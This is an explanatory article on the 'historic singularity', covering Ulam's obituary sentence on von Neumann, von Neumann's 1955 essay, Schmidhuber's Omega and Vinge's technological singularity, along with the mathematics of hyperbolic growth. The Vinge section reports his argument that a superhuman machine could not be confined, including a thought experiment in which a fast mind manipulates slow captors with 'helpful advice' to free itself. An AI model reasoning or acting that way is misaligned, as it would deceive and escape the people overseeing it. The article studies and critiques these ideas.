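# The historic singularity: the idea that human history is converging on a single point

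## What does "historic singularity" mean?

The historic singularity is a supposed point in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. People who expect such a point usually argue that history is accelerating. Populations and economies appear to have grown ever faster, major turning points appear to come closer together towards the present, and a process that keeps speeding up may reach some kind of limit. The idea reached print in 1958, in a mathematician's memoir of a dead friend, and later writers have used it for different claims about how people live, about machines, or only about the spacing of historical dates.

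### Three claims under one name

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be carrying humanity towards a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam gives no date for this singularity and does not mention thinking machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, proposed a narrower idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The decisive event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks together with their users, or in biologically improved people. Writers call his version the technological singularity. Vinge distinguished it from the older idea of von Neumann, who he thought was still considering normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge argued, such progress would bring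 only a glut of technical riches.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber arranges the major events of the past 40,000 years so that each interval between them is half as long as the one before. Intervals that keep halving shrink to zero at a definite moment, which he puts at about 2040 and writes as Ω (Omega). He also suspects that the pattern may come from the way people remember the past.

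Any of the three could be true without the others. War, plague or a run of ordinary inventions could end human affairs as we know them without any superhuman mind existing, which would make Ulam's sentence true and Vinge's forecast false. Conversely, people might build a greater-than-human intelligence, confine it and use its results as they use any other tool. The engineer Eric Drexler hoped for something like this. Vinge thinks confinement would fail, but that requires a separate argument. Such a machine could also arrive without milestones converging, since somebody could build one in a century whose turning points were evenly spaced.

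Convergence could be real without leading to either of the other outcomes. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) finds that lists of milestones fit a converging curve very closely, but he does not expect an explosion at the date when the curve converges. He thinks that date more likely marks the point after which change begins to slow.

### What mathematicians mean by a singularity

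A function has a singularity at a point where it has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The standard example is 1/x at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero, 1/x grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. But a singularity need not involve infinity. The absolute value of x, which turns negative numbers positive and leaves the rest alone, equals 0 at x = 0 but has a sharp corner there, which mathematicians also count as a singularity.

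Ulam's full phrase was "essential singularity". In complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers, this means a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at z = 0, because it grows without bound as z approaches zero through positive numbers but shrinks to zero as z approaches through negative numbers. The curves that later writers fit to history behave more simply, and most of them go to infinity the way 1/x does as x approaches zero. Ulam does not explain whether he chose "essential" for its technical meaning.

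In a black hole, the singularity is the place where the equations of general relativity give infinite curvature and so can no longer describe what happens.

Vinge (2005) drew on both mathematics and physics when he explained his choice of the word "singularity" in a talk. He took the loss of some regularity from mathematics, adding that nothing has to become infinite, and took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. His technological singularity therefore does not require a particular growth curve, whereas Schmidhuber's Ω does.

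### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x be any growing quantity, such as a population or the output of an economy, and let k be a positive constant. Growth is exponential when the increase per year is a fixed proportion of what is already there:

dx/dt = kx

The doubling time is then about 0.69/k years and never changes. Something that grows by 7 per cent a year doubles roughly every ten years. It becomes enormous, but it is still finite on every date.

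Growth is hyperbolic, in the simplest case, when the increase depends on the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = kx²

Here the proportional growth rate is kx, which rises along with x. Once x has doubled, the growth rate has doubled too, and the next doubling takes half as long. The equation is easiest to solve by following 1/x instead of x, because 1/x falls by the same amount k every year. A quantity that falls steadily must reach zero on some date T, and when 1/x reaches zero, x is infinite:

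x = 1/(k(T − t))

The date T is a finite-time singularity.

Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 20 years. Each term covers half the remaining distance to 20, so the sum approaches 20 but never passes it. The first ten doublings multiply x by 1,024 and end about a week before the 20 years are up. An exponential curve with the same first doubling has only quadrupled by then, and takes a century to grow by a factor of 1,024.

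The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) applies the same series to what he calls a speed explosion in *The Singularity*. In his example, artificial intelligences design the chips they run on, and doubling a chip's speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would prevent this. He distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's term for a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, because machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that Good never turned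 his idea into a model with a finite date.

Growth need not be proportional to the square of x to produce a finite-time singularity. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) shows that one appears whenever the proportional growth rate rises with any positive power of x, however small. If the rate rises only with the tenth root of x, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the infinite series of doublings takes about 149 years in total, so x still becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg (2009) similarly concludes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

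Accelerating growth, however, does not always become infinite on a finite date. Suppose successive doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. The doubling time approaches zero, but the total time increases without limit. A thousand doublings take about 75 years and a million take about 144. This growth is far faster than exponential, but output remains finite on every date. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call it a "Type I growth explosion" when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite on a finite date.

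Which type a real process would follow depends partly on how long its feedback loop takes. The central point of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, is that growth cannot go to infinity at a fixed date unless the time each pass through the loop takes falls rapidly to zero. In a model with steps of fixed length, each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so the total stays finite. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports that the stepwise version of its model does not diverge in finite time. Chip factories, experiments and human generations all take time, so it seems fair to ask anyone who proposes a finite-time singularity what would shrink those delays.

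### From shrinking gaps to a date

Schmidhuber's claim concerns gaps between events, and it takes one more step to connect it with the growth curves. Put a milestone at time t, with Ω − t years still to run. If every gap is half the previous one, the next milestone falls exactly halfway to Ω, and the gap before it is (Ω − t)/2. The event rate is one divided by the gap:

event rate = 2/(Ω − t)

This is the same hyperbolic formula, with Ω in place of T. Korotayev fits lists of milestones with the general form C/(t* − t), where t* is his symbol for the singular date. C = 2 when each gap between milestones is half the previous one.

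Schmidhuber's description of the intervals as "exponentially declining" can be confusing. It is correct when counting from one event to the next, because each interval is a constant fraction of the one before it. Measured against the calendar, however, the intervals shrink linearly to zero at Ω, so the rate of events grows hyperbolically, increasing without limit as Ω approaches. If the rate instead grew exponentially in calendar time, say by doubling every century, it would be finite in 2040 and in every later year, and there would be no date at which it became infinite. Evidence that computers have doubled in speed at regular intervals therefore doesn't support a date of convergence, because it shows only exponential growth.

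The series converges if the ratio of each gap to the previous one is any constant below one, but the date of convergence is very sensitive to that ratio. Suppose the latest gap on a list was 20 years. If each gap is half the previous one, the series converges 20 years after the latest milestone. With a ratio of 0.6 it converges 30 years after, and with 0.8 it converges 80 years after. A small disagreement about which events belong on the list can therefore move the supposed end of the series by decades.

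### Where the formula fails

Schmidhuber's scheme has a milestone 20 years before Ω. After thirteen more halvings, less than a day remains, and an unlimited number of further revolutions, each as important as printing or the steam engine, would have to fit into it. One can take the earlier part of the pattern seriously without believing this. A formula for people, goods or events that becomes infinite at T must stop being true by T, and may well fail long before. The formula can't be used to predict what happens at T instead.

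One of Johansen and Sornette's curves for world population gives an infinite number of people on its critical date, which they call impossible on a finite Earth. They treat singularities as idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime. That is a reasonable working assumption in physics, but a change of regime can be almost anything, such as a collapse, a plateau or a return to exponential growth. They also give an example in which the quantity stays finite at the critical date and only its growth rate becomes infinite. A population could leave its hyperbola simply because couples have fewer children, so Ulam's claim needs a further reason why the end of the trend should also be the end of human affairs as we know them.

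The logistic curve is the usual model of growth that runs into a limit. It is S-shaped and follows the equation

dx/dt = rx(K − x)

where r is a positive constant and K is a ceiling, such as the largest population that the land can feed. While x is far below K, the bracket hardly changes and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and flattens out afterwards. The table compares the three kinds of growth. Each curve starts at 1 with a first doubling of 10 years, and the ceiling of the logistic curve is 1,000.

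| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 4 |
| 50 | 32 | no meaningful value | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no meaningful value | 509 |
| 150 | 32,768 | no meaningful value | 971 |

For the first fifty years, an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell the exponential column from the logistic one, and so would not expect the ceiling.

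Hyperbolic growth can also arise from the logistic equation. Johansen and Sornette let the population ceiling rise with the population, reasoning that people invent farming, fertilisers and vaccines. If the ceiling rises faster than the population, growth never slows and the population tends to infinity at a finite date, but growth does slow once the ceiling stops rising. *Models of singularity* (2011) includes this milder, logistic case in its typology, where "singularity" would refer to the inflection point, a historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one.

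## Who coined the phrase?

In his memoir, Ulam wrote of an "essential singularity in the history of the race" but left unclear whether the expression was his own or von Neumann's. The phrase "historic singularity" does not appear in the memoir. Schmidhuber used it in papers he published almost fifty years later.

### One sentence in an obituary

John von Neumann, born in Budapest in 1903, worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory, the first electronic computers and the atomic bomb. After he died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam to write an article about him. Ulam had known him for 25 years and worked with him at Los Alamos. The article combines a survey of von Neumann's mathematics with personal memories. The singularity appears on the fifth page, where Ulam describes how von Neumann talked with his friends.

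Just before mentioning the singularity, Ulam reports that von Neumann, who knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, feared that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science. Ulam quotes him directly: "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The next sentence is not in quotation marks. In it, Ulam writes that one conversation dealt with the acceleration of technology and with changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". He then turns to von Neumann's sense of humour and never returns to the subject.

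Ulam doesn't date the conversation or name the people who took part. Vinge and Schmidhuber both date the idea to the 1950s, which is correct for the publication but only a guess for the conversation. Ulam's wording is also more cautious than later writers tend to suggest. He writes that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, and he doesn't report that von Neumann predicted one. The sentence comes straight after the remark about science, and may extend the worry that people might lose interest in theorems to a worry that the whole way of life in which they prove them might end.

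Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's computers at length, along with his unfinished theory of automata, but he does not connect either with the singularity. Ulam instead connects a great upheaval with nuclear energy. He writes that von Neumann believed its release would change society more profoundly than any earlier discovery, and that as a very young man von Neumann had guessed it would become available in his lifetime and "change the order of human activities".

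The sentence also appears in an earlier typescript, which survives in the correspondence of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). On 30 December 1957 Ulam sent the typescript to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam apologised for writing it in haste and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer answered ten days later that he would not change a word. The printed version differs in many small ways, but the sentence about the singularity is the same in both. Ulam therefore had the phrase by the end of 1957, and an editor is unlikely to have supplied it.

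### Ulam's word or von Neumann's?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that Ulam had "paraphrased John von Neumann as saying" the sentence, which Vinge then set out as a quotation. He added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". But a paraphrase gives one person's meaning in another's words, so it cannot show that von Neumann used that term. Vinge copied the sentence accurately, but anyone who first read it in his essay would naturally take it for von Neumann's own.

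Ulam's writing habits count somewhat against that reading. He uses quotation marks for von Neumann's exact words, as with the remark about science and a joke at Los Alamos that modern mathematics could be applied after all. He omits them when he summarises an opinion, such as von Neumann's belief that mathematical powers decline after about the age of 26. The singularity sentence has neither quotation marks nor a "he said". Ulam also uses the expression "history of the race" 34 pages later, in his own summary of von Neumann's views on nuclear energy. Ulam liked mathematical jokes too, and remembers von Neumann moving "in small steps with considerable random acceleration".

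There is also evidence that von Neumann coined the phrase. Immediately after the singularity sentence, Ulam says that von Neumann used to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically. "Essential singularity in the history of the race" would be a good example. Von Neumann also knew a great deal of history, which Ulam thought was his main interest after science, and remembered all the anecdotes in Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*.

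If von Neumann did coin the phrase, he may not have meant it very strictly. Ulam gives another example of how he talked. When the two men outlined a calculation for a thermonuclear reaction, von Neumann guessed that it would take more arithmetic steps than humanity had ever performed. They then realized that the world's schoolchildren do more multiplications than that in a few years.

It is probably fairest to credit Ulam as the writer of the sentence and von Neumann as a likely source of the idea. Neither the obituary nor the typescript shows who first said "singularity".

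It is also possible that somebody else applied the word to history first. In ordinary English a singularity can be anything peculiar or unique, so a historian could have used the word for an event without thinking of mathematics. Decades before Ulam's sentence, the American historian Henry Adams had proposed the idea that history accelerates towards a limit.

### Why "essential"?

Any explanation of the adjective "essential" is an interpretation. Both men knew complex analysis well, where an essential singularity is the most severe of the three kinds of isolated singularity.

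- A removable singularity is only a gap. The function sin(z)/z has no value at z = 0, but it approaches 1 from every direction, so one can fill the gap with 1.
- At a pole the function goes to infinity from every direction, as 1/z does at z = 0. Multiplying by a high enough power of z repairs it.
- At an essential singularity neither remedy works. The earlier example, e^(1/z), equals 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) and so on without end. Multiplying by any power of z deals with some of these terms but always leaves infinitely many that misbehave at zero.

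Émile Picard proved in the nineteenth century that in any region around an essential singularity, however small, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z), which has its essential singularity at z = 0, the exception is the value 0. The function equals 5, for instance, when z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πik), where i is the square root of −1 and k is any whole number. As k grows, these solutions approach zero. Knowing that z is very close to zero therefore reveals almost nothing about the function's value.

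Applied to history, an essential singularity would mean that people near it could not tell what was coming, because almost anything could happen. The hyperbolic curves that later writers fitted to history have poles, not essential singularities, so if Ulam meant "essential" in the technical sense, he was not describing curves of that kind.

Another mathematical metaphor on the next page supports the technical reading. Ulam says there that von Neumann's knowledge of the past shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first known. For example, the sum 1 + x + x² + x³ + ... has a finite value only when x lies between −1 and 1. Within that range it equals 1/(1 − x), a formula that also gives values outside the range, such as −1/2 at x = 3. In complex analysis, a function's values on a small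 patch determine every such extension, but the extension cannot pass through a singularity.

In the typescript he sent to Oppenheimer, Ulam had written "analytic prolongation", another term for analytic continuation. If forecasting is a kind of continuation, "singularity" is a natural name for the point where it fails. Since Ulam uses the continuation metaphor in his own voice, he could easily have come up with the singularity metaphor too.

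The mathematical meaning isn't a perfect fit, though. In the complex plane one can go around an isolated singularity, and e^(1/z) behaves well on the other side. History moves along a single line, so it cannot make that detour, but a mathematician who wanted a strict image of something that cannot continue could have used a better term, "natural boundary", which is a curve across which a function has no continuation. Perhaps "essential" just meant "fundamental".

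Ulam also assesses von Neumann's forecasting. Around 1930 von Neumann estimated that German universities would appoint three professors in the next three years, while forty junior lecturers were waiting for posts, and he expected politics to make intellectual work very difficult. Ulam calls most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of historical events, possibly because of game theory. His failed postwar prediction is a reason for caution in citing him as an authority for a coming break in history.

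### What von Neumann wrote himself

Von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955) is a better guide to his views than someone else's memory of a conversation. He wrote it for "The Fabulous Future", a series in the business magazine *Fortune*, whose editors, according to The Free Press, had asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. His essay was much gloomier than the series title, and began by describing a world in a "rapidly maturing crisis".

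His explanation starts with an observation that seems to go against the idea that history is speeding up. Since the eighteenth century, industry had brought cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, each of which strengthened the other two. But people still reacted, decided and changed their habits at about the same pace as before, so they used the new speed mainly to operate over larger areas in the same time, rather than to do the same things in less time. The resulting growth of states and economies had absorbed the tensions that technology created.

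Von Neumann thought that by the middle of the twentieth century the expansion had nearly reached the size of the Earth. His clearest evidence came from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had enough territory. Aircraft and nuclear weapons had since made every country too small. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor nuclear invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a defence.

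In a later passage, reproduced on the website organism.earth, he blamed the crisis on the speed of progress, its "probable further acceleration" and effects that were now as large as the globe. People could no longer absorb more acceleration by spreading out. This is the closest he comes to a mechanism for the singularity in Ulam's sentence, and it doesn't require anything to become infinite. Even steady exponential growth will eventually reach the limits of a finite planet, but that ends only spreading out as a way of coping with new technology.

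The essay also contains forecasts. Its text is available with a blogger's comments in Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018). Von Neumann thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would learn to alter the climate on purpose. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He expected computers, some of which already had 10,000 vacuum tubes, to spread from calculation and accounting into economic planning and factory control. He treats them here as tools for people to use and does not suggest that they might think for themselves or design better computers.

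Fabius Maximus gives him credit for the passages on automation and carbon dioxide. But the blogger finds him far too optimistic about free energy and the science needed to control the climate, since both still seemed distant more than sixty years later.

In the closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, von Neumann warns that nobody can work out the social effects of technology in advance and that most first guesses are wrong. He expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980 but gave no date for its end, and said that nobody could know what would follow it. He rejected bans on particular technologies, partly because useful and harmful inventions are so closely linked. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes a passage in which he hopes instead that people will make small, correct decisions from day to day or year to year.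 He thought humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

Von Neumann's 1955 essay makes it very plausible that he talked with Ulam about accelerating technology and an unpredictable break in history. The essay's ending sounds more hopeful than Ulam's sentence, but the two are compatible, because human affairs "as we know them" could stop while people carried on in some other way. Von Neumann called the danger a "crisis" in the essay, so it remains unclear whether he or Ulam first called it a singularity.

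### Schmidhuber's phrase and Teilhard's Omega

In his 2006 paper on the convergence of history, Schmidhuber compared his own idea with "Ulam's concept of an approaching *historic singularity*". He cited *The Singularity Is Near*, a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, rather than the obituary. In a survey of the past and future of artificial intelligence titled *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) wrote that the term was "apparently due to" Ulam and that Vinge had popularised it.

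Schmidhuber was right to add "apparently" when he attributed the phrase to Ulam. Ulam applied the word "singularity" to history but did not use the phrase "historic singularity", and Vinge's title has "technological singularity". Schmidhuber may have shortened Ulam's expression himself or taken the short form from somebody else. The change in meaning matters more, because Schmidhuber treats "historic singularity" as another name for his Ω, while Ulam mentions no shrinking intervals and no year. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the word to Ulam, but not Schmidhuber's claim.

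The name Omega comes from religion. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin was a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. He died in 1955, and his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, appeared later that year. He believed that matter tends to organise itself into increasingly complex forms, and that consciousness increases with complexity. In his view, life had grown out of matter and thought out of life, and human thought now formed a new layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere. Because the Earth's surface is limited, he argued, a growing population cannot keep spreading out and has to live and think in ever closer contact. Teilhard expected this process to end with human minds united around a supreme centre of consciousness, the Omega Point, without losing their individuality. As a Christian, he identified that centre with Christ.

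Teilhard and von Neumann both reasoned from the Earth's limited surface, but Teilhard expected it to lead to union and von Neumann expected it to lead to danger.

Schmidhuber dates Teilhard's term to 1916 but gives no source for the year. He keeps the name, the Greek letter and the general idea of history converging on a final point, but leaves out God, the union of minds and Teilhard's reasons for expecting convergence. In Schmidhuber's version, the gaps between important events converge, and he expects this to happen at about the time when single machines approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. Teilhard did not derive Omega from a list of shrinking intervals, so his book is not independent evidence for a date around 2040.

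## What did Vernor Vinge argue?

Vinge argued that if people create something more intelligent than themselves, it will take over the work of invention, and people living beforehand have no good way of knowing what it will invent. He was reasoning from a cause, whereas Schmidhuber later looked for a pattern in the dates of past events. Vinge developed the argument over about 25 years and retreated from part of it in response to criticism.

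### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

In a 2001 interview, Vinge traced the term "technological singularity" to a 1982 scientific panel. It occurred to him there that if anyone created an intelligence equal to a human one, things would very soon be different, because people would no longer supply the creative impetus. He then wrote a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". SF Dictionary's *Singularity*, an entry in a historical dictionary of science fiction, includes the interview and a passage from the column.

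Vinge begins with the creation of intelligences greater than our own. He compares what follows to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and writes that the world will then "pass far beyond our understanding". He also says that science-fiction writers like himself could not set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between held back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

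In March 1993 Vinge presented a much fuller argument at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He again described science fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong after the singularity. The writers' difficulty is weak evidence for his forecast, since it shows only that some of them already expected such machines.

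### How greater-than-human intelligence might arise

Vinge's 1993 argument starts from computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He thought people would probably need hardware as powerful as a human brain to build a mind equal to a human one, and in practice considerably more powerful hardware, because writing the software would involve many false starts. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates as well, and said he would be surprised if the event happened "before 2005 or after 2030".

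That range depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years from 1992, they close the smaller gap in about 20 years, around 2012. They close the larger one in about 66 years, around 2058, which is well outside Vinge's range.

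Vinge's use of a growth curve is much less ambitious than Schmidhuber's. He uses an exponential trend only to estimate when it will cross a threshold. His predictions about what happens after that rest on his argument about intelligence.

He saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with their users.
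- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge found the variety of routes reassuring because only one has to work. But he also said the first three depend largely on better hardware, so if hardware doesn't improve enough, all three could fail, and only the biological route could easily continue.

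Vinge called improving people through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems. He claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. To encourage research, he suggested that some chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. He had also hoped that this route would be safer, but one of his reviewers objected that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human minds, while a mind designed from scratch might be kinder.

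It is hard to say when a network of people and machines would count as superhuman. In one of the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan argues that this kind of singularity has already happened, because companies build Boeing 747s, which he had heard no single person can fully understand. Vinge said in 2005 that humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If so, a network can be more capable than any one person without ending the human era, and Vinge never gives a stricter test for networks.

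### Why it would speed up progress

Vinge drew on the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom he quotes at length, for the feedback at the centre of his argument. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

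Good's reasoning makes one improvement plausible, since a better designer than any human should be able to improve on a human design. But an explosion requires a long series of large improvements, so the gains must not shrink too quickly. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, and each later generation adds half the percentage gain of the one before, the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

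Vinge used an analogy from evolution to support the idea of a very large gain. In natural selection, changes are tested in the real world, so an adaptation takes many generations. People can imagine the results of an action and reject most bad ideas without trying them. Vinge estimated that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argued that machines simulating outcomes at much higher speeds would produce a change as radical as the one that separated humans from other animals.

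The analogy gives a reason why a faster way of testing ideas could matter enormously. But it relies on only one past transition, and humans took a very long time after it to invent farming. The analogy also works best for problems that a simulation can settle. A designer who doesn't know how a new material behaves still has to make some and measure it, even if they think very fast.

Vinge thought that Good had understood runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Good imagined a machine that people might still use. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

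### Why nobody would stop it

Vinge argued that if the technological singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the danger and fears it. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom only ensures that someone else gets them first.

Vinge again pointed to competition when he answered Drexler's proposal that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. One way to confine a machine is to build rules into its mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the more dangerous model.

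Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against physical confinement. In it, you are locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. You can communicate with them only a little, but you have more than 2,700 years to think for each day that passes for them. Vinge had little doubt that you could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

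Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is human in quality but runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and clearly doubted it. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only faster versions of ourselves.

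The argument from competition is persuasive for small improvements that bring an immediate advantage, because a company or army that gives them up falls behind. It is less persuasive for a final step that everyone believes to be fatal, since nobody would gain by taking it first. Vinge would presumably answer that nobody can recognise the final step in advance. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. He wrote that people could still have some influence by choosing the initial conditions, although, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which push was the right one.

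### A cause without an infinity

Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and treated the speed of progress as a consequence of it. He also wrote of an "exponential runaway", but exponential growth stays finite at every date.

In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that some resistance always keeps a real process from becoming singular. Vinge agreed that his version did not require anything to become infinite. When another critic, Peter McCluskey, complained about the mathematical overtones of the word "singularity", Vinge admitted that they were probably its greatest weakness. He liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", but noted that people sometimes associate that word with religion.

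Unlike von Neumann and the curve-fitters, Vinge emphasized a cause, superhuman intelligence. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that without it, progress probably wouldn't become too fast for people to understand. Chalmers later defined a singularity similarly, as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Neither definition includes a date or the shape of a curve.

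### When the feedback would produce a date

Vinge's feedback gives a date if we add an assumption about how hard each improvement is. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described a runaway of this kind in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on artificial intelligence, gave a simple version in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which Hanson quotes in the posts by Finney and colleagues. In this version, computers equal to human researchers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so computing power goes to infinity after four years. Chalmers later used the same numbers in his example.

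Yudkowsky assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work. To relax this, let the first doubling take D years, and let each later doubling need r times as much work as the one before. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last:

total time = D(1 + r/2 + (r/2)² + (r/2)³ + ...)

If r is below 2, the terms shrink and the sum is 2D/(2 − r). With r = 1, every doubling needs the same work, and speed becomes infinite after 2D years. With r = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes D years and speed grows exponentially, never becoming infinite. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes two years.

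| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (r) | Length of the first three doublings, in years | Time until speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.805 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5 | never |

The formula agrees with the growth equations described earlier. When r = 1, the proportional growth rate rises in step with speed, which gives the simplest hyperbola. When r is between 1 and 2, the rate rises with a smaller positive power of speed, which still leads to infinity on a finite date. At r = 2 the power is zero and growth is exponential. Above 2 the power is negative, so growth is slower than exponential.

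A small error in r can therefore move the date by decades or remove it. A fixed delay in each round, such as three months in a factory, also removes the date, although speed could still rise sixteenfold a year.

Hanson thought the evidence was against a low value of r. He argued that far more people were designing hardware than before, but hardware's doubling time had not fallen in proportion. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. If more people take the same time to achieve the next doubling, that doubling took more work, so r must have been above 1. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures, and the selected posts contain none. Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next one. He could see why this would make progress exponential, but not why progress would be explosive.

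Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the series to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified continuing it to infinity. His real view was more extreme in one respect, because he expected better thinking to contribute as well as faster thinking. He estimated that with computing power equal to a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman researcher within five years. Nobody knows how much work a given improvement in the quality of thought would take, so this part of his argument cannot give a value for r.

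### Is the future beyond it unknowable?

In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate to test Vinge's ideas. He invited 34 people to comment, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. They continued the discussion that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

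Vinge usually heard the objection that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one, but the 1998 commentators more often attacked his claim that the future after superhuman minds is unknowable. Vinge had compared people facing such minds to goldfish facing people, and Hanson argued that the comparison fails. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. Humans have language and general concepts, and already know a good deal about how different kinds of mind can work, so they should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable mind, even if they need a long explanation. Hanson thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, but not unknowable.

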